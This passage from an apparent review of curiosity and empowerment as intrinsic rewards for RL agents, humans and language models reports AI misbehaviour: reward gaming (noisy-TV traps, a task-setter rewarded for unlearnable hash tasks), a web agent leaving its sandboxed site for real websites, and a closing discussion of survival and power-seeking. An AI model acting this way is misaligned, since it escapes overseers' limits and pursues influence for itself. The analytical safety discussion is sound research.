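The agent's reward was the world model's raw prediction error. Burda and colleagues compared several ways of describing the screen to this model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. The features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which keep whatever helps to identify the agent's last action, worked much better. In 75% of the Atari games, the curious agent using these features outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random. With arbitrary features from a fixed random network, it did so in 70%.

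The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent can score highly just by staying alive, so a signal that the game is over gives away part of the task. Without the signal, dying only sent the agent back to the start. The agent still learned to avoid dying, because it had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the curious agent kept hitting bricks and so scored points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they crashed the program that ran the game.

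Outscoring random button presses is a weak test, and the curious agent scored worse than random in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results depend as much on the games as on the reward, and may not carry over to natural environments, which nobody designed to teach anything.

The study included a small test of whether the learning carried over. It moved agents trained on Mario's first level to the second or third level, still without a score, and compared them with agents that started there from scratch. Earlier training helped on the second level. On the third, where the colours change from day to night, it helped only the agents with action-based features.

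For the noisy-TV test, the researchers built a maze of nine rooms and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. An agent with only this reward never found the room. With a curiosity reward added, it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. The action-based features offered little protection because the agent itself caused the change on the screen.

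### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge was a harder test because its first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar screens instead of unpredictable ones. Without access to the game score, the agents regularly found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. In four of five runs with the best settings, the agent's best game scored 6,700 points.

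The average human player scores 4,753, but the agents' scores are from their best games, and the agents did not always score so highly. They picked up keys because keys led to new rooms, and they had no reason to keep doing this once it had become familiar.

When the researchers added the game score to the reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the curiosity reward and 400 with a reward for failing to predict the next screen. This last agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms, an unintended case of the noisy television problem. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not tell which room it would be in next.

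The agent rewarded for unfamiliar screens also behaved oddly. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. These moments are hard to reach and survive, so they remained rare in its experience.

The agent also planned poorly. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so a player must save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. The agent rarely did this. One run passed the level once, but Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could handle local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that had to be coordinated over a long time.

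Later work has improved on these results. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) used learning progress and achieved a non-trivial score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked further ahead than the next screen by training a network to recognise which later states tend to follow a given state and action. They rewarded the agent when the state that actually followed was a poor match. A simulated humanoid with this reward learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which agents with the other rewards never did. Random noise did not distract the agent in a noisy-TV test, because it did not help the network tell which states belonged together.

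### Two policies and a skill classifier

Until recently, nobody had shown anything similar for potential empowerment, because methods that seek it worked only in small or simple worlds. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues presented a method for larger ones in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Their agent has two policies. One carries out skills, and the other seeks states with high potential empowerment. A classifier much like DIAYN's discriminator connects the two. Each round of training works as follows:

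1. The state-seeking policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
2. The agent draws a skill code at random and follows that skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in a survival game.
3. The classifier learns to identify the code from the state in which the skill began and a later state.
4. The skill policy earns a reward for reaching states from which the classifier can identify the code.
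5. The agent averages the expected reward of eight random skills from a given state. This is its estimate of the state's empowerment, and it becomes the reward of the state-seeking policy.

The code z is a list of numbers that represents a direction. For a skill that starts in state s₀ and leads to s₊, the classifier calculates the score

f(z) = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ,

where φ is a neural network that turns each state into a list of numbers and τ is a constant. The score is high if the skill has moved the agent in the direction of its code. The reward compares this with the scores of random codes z′:

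r = f(z) − log(average of e^f(z′)).

Suppose there are only two codes, which point in opposite directions. If the skill moves far enough to give its own code a score of 2 and the other a score of −2, the reward is 0.675 nats. The maximum for two equally likely codes is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so moving twice as far would add less than 0.02. A skill that goes nowhere earns zero.

Switching between policies makes the agent practise its skills in the places it has chosen to go, not just where it started. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately from the same starting state, the state-seeking policy no longer found good positions reliably. They also prove that their training method never reduces the skills' influence if the classifier is perfect and every update improves the policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence that the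 method works comes from experiments.

### An ant, a ball and some blocks

In the first experiments, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant shared a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment was measured over all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. From that point, its skills took it in different directions. When empowerment was measured over only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. As with Klyubin and colleagues' movable box, the agent's behaviour depended on which changes the designer included in the measure.

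A robot gripper showed the same pattern with three blocks in a corner. It moved behind the blocks, where it could easily reach them, and waited until a skill took over and knocked them around. Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, including Mohamed and Rezende's. Both earlier methods left the ant almost motionless in the first experiment. The comparison is imperfect because neither had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to write part of the code themselves.

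High information sometimes came with trivial behaviour. In one variant, the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements of the ant, so the estimated empowerment was high although the ant hardly went anywhere. The researchers countered this by adding random noise to the states the classifier saw, much as Jung and colleagues had. They also limited the form of the classifier. With a more flexible classifier, the ant's estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was worse, and in the ball experiment the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 with the limited one. The researchers therefore judged the agents by measures such as distance to the ball as well as by the information.

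### Building and surviving in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. A player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off enemies, and can unlock 22 achievements. Ji and colleagues trained five agents in a fast version of the game without rewarding any achievement. The agents unlocked seven or eight per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic reward, from Mohamed and colleagues.

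In a typical episode, the state-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Then, depending on which skill it followed, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Early in training, one agent built a kind of house around itself from plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, much as Mohamed and Rezende's agent had learned to escape a predator. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft complex items.

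It is less clear how much of this came from empowerment itself. The researchers counted only the agent's influence over its inventory of materials and tools. Many of the achievements consist of getting something that appears in the inventory, so this choice already pointed the agent towards them. Even the house may partly be a side effect of this choice, since placing a table uses wood and so changes the inventory.

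The pictures of tool-making, building and fighting each come from a single training run. Ji and colleagues also show structures from the other four runs, but they selected the episodes, so the pictures do not show how often the agents build.

The lead over the earlier method is also uncertain. The paper's main text gives 1 billion training steps for both methods, but its list of settings gives 2 billion for the new one, plus 0.9 simulated steps per step of play to train the classifier. Longer training may explain part of the difference.

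The most awkward result for empowerment concerns the second term in the reward, the comparison with random codes. This term makes the reward an estimate of influence, but it also reduces the benefit of going further once the classifier can recognise a skill. Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. An agent that never used the term unlocked more than nine achievements, but its reward did not estimate empowerment. An agent that used it from the start, and so pursued empowerment most strictly, did worst of the three, unlocking far fewer than seven.

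### Comparing the two on later tasks

These experiments mostly measured what agents did while pursuing their reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing self-improvement. It tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system, DreamerV3, which trains its policies on imagined experience inside a world model. Each agent first explored using only its intrinsic reward. The researchers then trained a policy for a particular task inside the resulting world model, before the agent had practised that task.

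The rewards fell into three families. Curiosity rewards were based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards were higher for rarely visited states. Competence rewards, like empowerment, were higher for actions or skills with distinguishable results. On 25 movement tasks in which simulated robots sensed their own joints, many of the rewards led agents to perform as well as one trained on the task. In Crafter, where the agents saw only images, the best reward led to 51% of a task-trained agent's performance. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family in both settings, while many competence rewards gave no benefit in Crafter.

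The researchers also trained the agents on the task itself. They kept each world model and its stored experience, reset everything specific to the task, and gave the agent 500,000 steps in Crafter with the task reward. The best agent scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent's intrinsic reward, Never Give Up, multiplies two measures of unfamiliarity, one based on the current episode and one on all of training. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, an agent using a re-implementation of the same reward had still not scored in Montezuma's Revenge after 50 million steps.

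The next table gives the average gains that Keller and colleagues report for some of the rewards across nine settings.

| Intrinsic reward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Rarely visited states (Proto-RL) | 25.8% |
| Unfamiliarity on two timescales (Never Give Up) | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8% |
| Raw prediction error | 17.7% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8% |
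| Unpredictable futures (Mohamed and colleagues) | 0.8% |

Curiosity rewards were the best family overall, but an entropy reward had the highest gain in the table. Raw prediction error did better than several more elaborate rewards, which suggests that noise was not a serious problem in these worlds. The reward from Mohamed and colleagues had ranked first in Crafter with a different learning system but produced almost no gain here, so a ranking from one learning system may not hold in another.

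The design also put competence rewards at a disadvantage, because skill learning mainly produces skills and the test kept only the world model and the stored experience. Keller and colleagues chose a world model that ignores skills to treat all the rewards alike, and they suggest planning with skills as future work. They also suspect that estimates of mutual information work poorly with images. Their agents explored Crafter for 5 million steps, a tiny fraction of what Ji and colleagues used, and Ji's agents received a list of facts about the game instead of images. The poor results for competence rewards therefore don't contradict the success of *Scaling Empowered Agents*, but they suggest that empowerment needs more favourable conditions.

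*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021), an older comparison, gave a more even result. It used small grid worlds with a single task reward at the end. The curious agent earned an extra reward when a network had trouble compressing and reconstructing what the agent saw. The empowerment agent used two predictors of the next observation, only one of which knew the agent's action. Its extra reward was the difference between their errors, because if knowing the action improves the prediction, the action must carry information about the result. This difference estimates the agent's effective empowerment over one step, not its potential empowerment.

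The table shows the average number of steps before success over ten runs, with unsolved runs counted as 10 million.

| World | Task reward only | With curiosity | With empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| A key and a locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| A corridor with a key behind one door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

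Agents learned fastest with curiosity in the three rooms and with empowerment in the corridor, though the differences in the corridor were not statistically significant. Both rewards helped a great deal in the three rooms, where the agent had to go through several doors before it could earn any external reward. In the corridor, the agent already learned quickly without an intrinsic reward, so there was little to gain from adding one.

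Garg and colleagues use empowerment to guide an agent's exploration. They estimate it from recordings of earlier behaviour and give the agent a bonus for reaching states with many possible futures, such as one in which it holds a key. This improved exploration in tasks where the agent had to reach a given goal. Here empowerment partly serves the same purpose as curiosity, because an agent has more to discover in places that offer many options.

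### Combining surprise and control

Mantiuk and colleagues added a reward for curiosity to a reward for control. Other researchers have tried to make the tension between surprise and control part of training. Rewarding and penalising surprise at the same time does not work, because the reward and the penalty cancel out or the stronger one outweighs the other.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) solves this with a game between two policies that share one agent. The Explore policy tries to lead the agent into surprising situations, and the Control policy tries to make what follows predictable. An agent that only avoided surprise could stay in a sealed room, but the Explore policy keeps taking it out, so the Control policy has to learn how to change the agent's surroundings. In tests that included Atari games and the shooting game Doom, this agent explored more thoroughly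 than agents trained with random network distillation or a reward for avoiding surprise.

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a single network for both roles and removes the competition between them, since training two opponents is difficult. In these methods, control means predictability, but a predictable situation doesn't necessarily offer many options. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* mainly measured exploration and left the use of its skills in later tasks for future work.

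Belikov proposes using the environment to help combine curiosity and empowerment. An agent with limited energy would run out if it stayed forever in front of a noisy screen or in a comfortable spot with many exits. This limit might break the habits in which agents tend to get stuck when they follow either reward, but the experiment is only planned so far.

### Language models that set their own tasks

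Researchers have also applied self-improvement to large language models, whose actions are mostly text. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that produce their own training tasks. Absolute Zero generates reasoning problems and checks them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger, which sets problems, and a Solver, which tries to solve them.

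Such a system needs problems of suitable difficulty. A common training method for language models, group relative policy optimization, generates several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. One simple way to reward the task-setter is

r = 1 − |2p − 1|,

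where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and 1 if it succeeds half the time.

This resembles learning progress because people and machines often improve fastest on tasks they can partly do. Suppose the probability of success p rises with skill k along an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏ). A small increase in skill then raises the success rate in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99 times in a hundred. Practice therefore probably helps most on tasks of middling difficulty. These tasks are also easier to identify, because the system measures success only once instead of before and after training.

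Four invented tasks show that the guess can be wrong. The last task is to give the final binary digit of a cryptographic hash, a number that a computer can calculate exactly but that looks random to anyone who can't do the calculation.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Reward for middling difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
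| Suitable puzzle | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Problem far too hard | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Last digit of a hash | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The solver guesses the digit correctly half the time and never improves, yet the task-setter keeps earning the highest possible reward. Running code to check the answer doesn't rule out this task, because the answer is well defined. This is the noisy-TV problem with difficulty in place of prediction error. Measuring whether the solver improves with practice would reveal the problem.

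Designers can also give a language model an exploration bonus for unfamiliar answers, on top of the reward for correct ones. The bonus encourages the model to try new approaches instead of repeating the first one that works. The task reward still determines which approaches the model keeps, so the bonus only helps the model learn a given task.

### Where the feedback comes from

Self-set tasks reduce the need for human-written problems, but something still has to judge the answers. Liu and colleagues sort the feedback in self-improving systems into four kinds: human guidance, direct signals from the environment, judgements by AI models, and feedback mechanisms that change with experience. Their examples include programs that use error messages to repair their own code and models that learn from human preferences. None of the four kinds is defined by curiosity or empowerment, though a system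 could use either within them.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to improve an agent's underlying model: the model can learn from examples it has generated, from its own evaluations, or from experience in an environment. The survey calls the first two "intrinsic" because the model produces the material itself. A model that writes and grades its own answers to mathematics problems is improving intrinsically in this sense, even though someone else chose the task.

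Absolute Zero lies between these cases. It chooses its own problems, much as a curious agent chooses its own experiments, but its designers limited it to problems that code can check. This gives it reliable feedback in programming and mathematics, but not in areas where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Agents have often had trouble improving without an outside judge. Liu and colleagues report that language models asked to correct themselves without reliable information about their errors can fail to improve or even get worse. Ren and colleagues describe the same dependence on outside judgment in EURISKO, Lenat's discovery program from the early 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules for finding interesting ideas, but much of its success depended on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

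## Do people and language models follow these drives?

Designers built an intrinsic reward into the agents that explored Crafter and Montezuma's Revenge, but any taste people have for control or learning must come from evolution, experience or reasoning. Psychologists have tested ideas like Salge and colleagues' behavioural hypothesis by letting people explore freely and checking whether empowerment or another measure predicts their choices.

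### Choosing what opens up more options

The largest data set comes from Little Alchemy 2, an online game that awards no points. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players, who on average tried 158 combinations and ended up with 51 elements.

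The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. This is much like counting reachable states, without taking the logarithm. A human leads to 83 others and an alien to one. Because players don't know the recipes, the researchers trained neural networks to predict from two elements' names whether they would combine and what they would make. Suppose the networks predicted a 50% chance that life and clay would combine, and that a successful combination had an 80% chance of making a human and a 20% chance of making an alien. The pair's expected empowerment would be 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1) = 33.3.

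The competing measure, uncertainty, is higher for elements the player has rarely used. An element used three times scores half as much as an unused one. Uncertainty is therefore a form of visit count, and it only roughly approximates curiosity.

The researchers compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen instead. In a model predicting the real choice, empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty had a weight of 0.22. Recency had a much larger weight, 1.76, because players tended to reuse the elements they had just used, which the game encourages by leaving those elements in the play area after a failed attempt. Adding recency to the model barely changed the weight of empowerment, which was then 0.40.

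A pair that doesn't work can't empower a player, so players might just have been choosing pairs they expected to work. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with other successful pairs, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. In another analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success, the weight was 0.12. A preference for success may therefore explain much, but not all, of the original result.

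The effect also depended on what players already knew. The researchers gave 97 paid participants a smaller version of the game, and gave 98 others a version with the same recipes but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the meaningful version and −0.05 in the scrambled one, where players had little basis for guessing which elements were versatile. These participants also earned money for finding new elements, which gave them a practical reason to prefer versatile ones. The original players earned nothing, but any who wanted a large collection had the same reason.

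Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, gave people more freedom. They let 24 adults and 26 children, all at least eight years old, play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated objective. Afterwards they calculated three quantities from each person's play:

- entropy, the variety of situations the player had been in;
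- information gain, estimated from how rarely the player had tried each action in each situation;
- empowerment, the one-step channel capacity of each situation, estimated from what the player had experienced and added up over all situations.

People who scored higher on entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements. The study found no such link for information gain, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. The study does not establish whether entropy or empowerment was the better predictor.

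Some of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. A player who reaches more situations adds more terms to the empowerment total. A situation is also defined partly by the player's inventory, which many achievements change. Someone who cared only about making tools would therefore score highly on empowerment too.

In both people and artificial agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This pattern is consistent with Cannell's idea that curiosity comes first and control later, but it can arise without a drive for either, because an agent trained directly on the achievements also showed it.

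Setting goals may also matter. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often, with remarks such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game. The correlation was 0.8, but the sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory.

### Control, variety and play

Experiments with simpler devices can separate control from variety. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. One machine made the same size of star whichever slot the star went into, another made a small, medium or large star depending on the slot, and the third made the three sizes at random. The machine whose output depended on the slot gives its user log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment. The other two give none, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the result.

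When asked which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the one with controllable variety, making it the most popular. When asked which they would keep for play, 59% of adults still chose it, but children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, with 31% choosing it. Both groups were more interested in the random machine for play than for work.

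The question about work gives participants a purpose for which anyone would want a versatile tool. The question about play is closer to the situation of an agent without a task, and empowerment predicts the adults' answers to it but not the children's. The researchers suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers may be noisier. Nine demonstrations may also have been too few to convince a child that the random machine was random, so it may still have seemed worth investigating.

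In a follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled a star's size and varied its brightness at random, while the other controlled brightness and varied size at random. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size. Both machines have the same empowerment, so people were choosing the control that suited the goal.

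The paper also describes older studies of infants, who can't have been following instructions. When a researcher tied a ribbon from a mobile to a three-month-old's foot, the baby learned to move the mobile by kicking. In other experiments, babies turned their heads to work a mobile or a pattern of lights, and kept doing so even when they barely looked at the result. They smiled and cooed when their own movements caused the effect, but not when it happened independently. In a study from 2023, babies alternated between kicking and lying still. This gave them less movement to watch, but it increased the mutual information between their actions and the mobile's. Alternating was also a good way to find out how the mobile worked, so it fits curiosity as well as empowerment.

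### Following progress

If learning progress drives people, they should stay with an activity while they are getting better at it. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) tested this with 382 adults, who guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families. Three families each had a rule that determined the food, and some rules were harder than others. In the fourth, the answer was random. After practicing with each family, participants chose a family before each of 250 guesses. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

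| Monster family | Share of choices, no goal | Share of choices, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, which decides the food | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features, one of them irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features, both needed | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random answers | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People who were trying to learn spent more than a third of their time on the family that nobody could learn, much like an agent in front of a noisy television. To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family i the value

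U_i = w_C × (share of recent guesses that were correct) + w_P × (recent change in that share),

and estimated the two weights for each person. A model with both terms predicted choices best for 74% of the people without a goal and 71% of those told to learn. Models with only the success rate or only progress did worse.

People respond to progress, but they don't all seek it. The weight they put on progress averaged close to zero in both groups and varied widely between people, so some must have tended to leave families on which they were improving. Among people guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by a preference for difficulty. This is some of the best evidence from people that pursuing learning progress leads to learning. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to a strategy, and fast learners have more progress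 to follow, so learning quickly may have led people to follow progress.

Young children show a similar tendency. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by the same group, found that people were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning faster there.

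It is less clear what kind of progress people track. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for a measure that counts a fall in performance as much as a rise. If a child's guesses suddenly get worse, the ordinary measure predicts that the child will leave the task, while theirs predicts that the child will stay to find out what changed. They call for new experiments to tell these measures apart.

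None of these studies compares learning progress with empowerment on the same choices, so they can't show which one people follow more closely.

### What a correlation can show

A measure can predict what people do because they want what it measures, because having it helps them get something else, or because skilled people end up with more of it. Players of Little Alchemy 2 could be attracted to versatile elements for either of the first two reasons, and high empowerment in Crafter could be a result of skill.

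People may also be choosing goals by a different rule. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people prefer goals on which they expect to do better than their current estimate. The appeal of a goal g is

U_g = V_g − V̂_g,

where V_g is the value the person can actually achieve and V̂_g is their estimate of it. If someone thinks they have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle and could in fact reach 80%, the appeal is 0.5. Once they know that they can solve it 80% of the time, the appeal is zero and they look for another goal. A player who chose goals this way would also try new things and build up skills.

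This account explains some behaviour that conflicts with both drives. People at risk of Huntington disease tend to avoid genetic testing, even though it would give them information and help them plan. Gershman attributes this to optimism, since an optimist can expect the result to disappoint. So far, the evidence comes from existing findings that fit the theory rather than from an experiment designed to test it against empowerment or curiosity.

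To test whether people value options even when they can no longer use them, researchers could tell players that the game will end after one more combination, then let them choose between making a human and an alien. Players who want options only to make more elements should no longer care which they get, while those who value options for their own sake should still prefer the human.

### Innate, learned or worked out

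Even a real preference for control could have different origins. Byrnes sorts behaviour that increases people's empowerment into three classes. Some of it comes from innate drives, as breathing does. Some is habit learned from experience, such as checking the weather forecast before going out. The rest comes from reasoning or from other people, such as avoiding prison without ever having been there.

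Cannell thinks that a few general drives, mainly for information and for options, explain most of what people learn to want. Babies first learn to control their limbs, then discover that their parents' beliefs strongly affect what happens to them and try to influence those too. He thinks the desire for status grows out of this rather than from a separate drive, and that fun is probably a by-product of seeking information and options. His essay called curiosity a subgoal of empowerment, but in the later debate with Byrnes he mostly agreed that curiosity is innate.

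Byrnes thinks the drives behind status, fun and many early movements are innate. His main objection to explaining them by empowerment is that nobody can work out what is empowering without knowing what comes next. A traveller might find lock picks useful in a city but only extra weight on a remote mountain, and a baby knows far less about its future than the traveller does. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that each species has drives to practise the movements it will need. Cannell replies that an animal only has to estimate its options from what it knows at the time. On this view, the same general drive produces flapping in bats and flailing in human babies because their limbs are built differently.

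One way to settle this would be to prevent a bat pup from sensing any effect of its flapping. A general drive for control should then lead it to stop, while a specific drive to flap should keep it going. The experiments with mobiles are less decisive. Evolution can't have prepared babies for a ribbon tied to the foot, so they must have some general way of discovering what they can control. But Byrnes accepts that babies would learn to use an unfamiliar gripper through curiosity or by chance, and denies only that this fully explains grasping and standing.

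The two also disagree about play-fighting, which may help an animal only years later. Byrnes argues that such a distant benefit can't teach a young animal to play. Cannell answers that empowerment is useful because it stands in for distant benefits, and describes a pet cat that learned to run from a dog because the dog pinned it down whenever it was caught. This example does more to explain how the cat plays than why it wants to play. Byrnes points out that rats still play after surgeons remove their cerebral cortex, and that laughter and similar signals of play are innate. These facts favour a built-in drive, since a rat without a cortex is unlikely to be estimating its future options.

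Byrnes also suspects that the desire for status is partly heritable, which would be odd if people sought status only because it is useful. Cannell replies that genes could set the balance between curiosity and the desire for options, and so affect the desire for status indirectly. Twin studies could test this by checking whether status-seeking is still heritable among people who are equally curious and keen on control in general.

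Another clue is behaviour that continues when it brings no advantage. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between food every time and food half the time. They preferred food half the time, but only if a coloured light signalled in advance whether it was coming. The light gave them 1 bit of information and no control. This suggests that information can be attractive without being useful, although the pigeons might also have learned a general habit of seeking information because it usually helps.

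Byrnes accepts that all the innate drives together may approximate a drive for empowerment. Fear of heights, for instance, protects people from falls that would end all their options. But this fear fits a drive for reproductive success just as well, so calling it an empowerment drive explains little about how it works. The remaining dispute is largely about how many separate rewards the brain has.

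### Language models in the same games

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human habits of exploration without being rewarded for exploring. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with Brändle and colleagues' human players in the game Little Alchemy 2. Each model was given the rules and 500 attempts.

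| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The comparison is unfair to the people, because 90% of them stopped before 500 attempts. Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight and relied on uncertainty. Only o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, gave empowerment more weight than people did. Raising the randomness of the other models' answers made them try less familiar elements but didn't make them favour versatile ones.

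The title refers to an analysis of Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity. Activity that predicted the model's choice was strongest in layer 1 and activity related to uncertainty in layer 2, while activity related to empowerment was strongest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model decides before it takes empowerment into account. This is a bold conclusion, because every answer passes through all the layers, and an early signal that predicts a choice need not be the decision itself.

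All four models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. A high score also doesn't prove that a model explored well, because lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online and the model may have memorized some in training.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on biochemical problems in which a model repeatedly chooses what to try next. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but they stayed close to what they had already tried and avoided uncertain options. A curious agent would be drawn to uncertain options, so these models behaved in almost the opposite way. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare its next choice was. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, their stated intentions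 and choices began to agree.

### Having influence and seeking it

Researchers can also measure how much influence a language model has while it works on a task. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this from transcripts of what the agent saw and did. Their method, EELMA, trains one network to judge how well a later observation fits the current one, and another that also knows the agent's action. The difference between their scores estimates

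log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)].

If an agent's click raises the chance of a web page appearing later from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2, the click contributes 2 bits. The average of these contributions over a transcript estimates the agent's effective empowerment.

In small text games, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 or higher with the true values, which the researchers could calculate. They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Models with more empowerment generally did better on three of the four sites, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no relation, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39. It was 0.71 in a test of customer-service agents, but that test included only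 three models.

Some models scored highly on measured influence through actions that didn't help with their tasks. In 40% of its attempts, one model left the imitation Reddit site for real websites, which raised its score. In the retail part of the customer-service test, the smaller models invented invalid commands, and each produced a different error message. Like the echo that can satisfy an agent in a world of text, these messages depended on what the model typed but gave it no useful control.

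All these figures describe influence that the models had. They don't show that any model sought it, and in every test the model was working on an assigned task. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could start. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it entered valid details. Because the task required logging in, both results would have occurred whether or not the model had a drive to gain access for its own sake.

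To find out whether a model seeks influence, researchers would have to offer it two equally good ways to finish a task, one of which also unlocked an account it didn't need. They could then vary whether more work might follow the task. A model that chose the extra access only when more work might follow would be treating influence as a means, while one that chose it even when no work remained would be behaving as if influence were a goal in itself.

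## What such objectives would mean for safety

An agent that gets better at many tasks can also do more damage. If its only reward is intrinsic, it has no goal that refers to people, so whether it would harm them depends on which situations earn it the most reward.

### Survival as part of the objective

The instrumental convergence argument holds that an agent with almost any goal has reason to survive, because survival helps it achieve that goal. An agent that seeks potential empowerment has reason to survive even without any further goal, because it cannot affect anything once it has stopped. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* accordingly puts the empowerment of an agent about to die near zero. Hayashi and Takahashi describe power-seeking as both a direct result of maximising empowerment and a means to reward.

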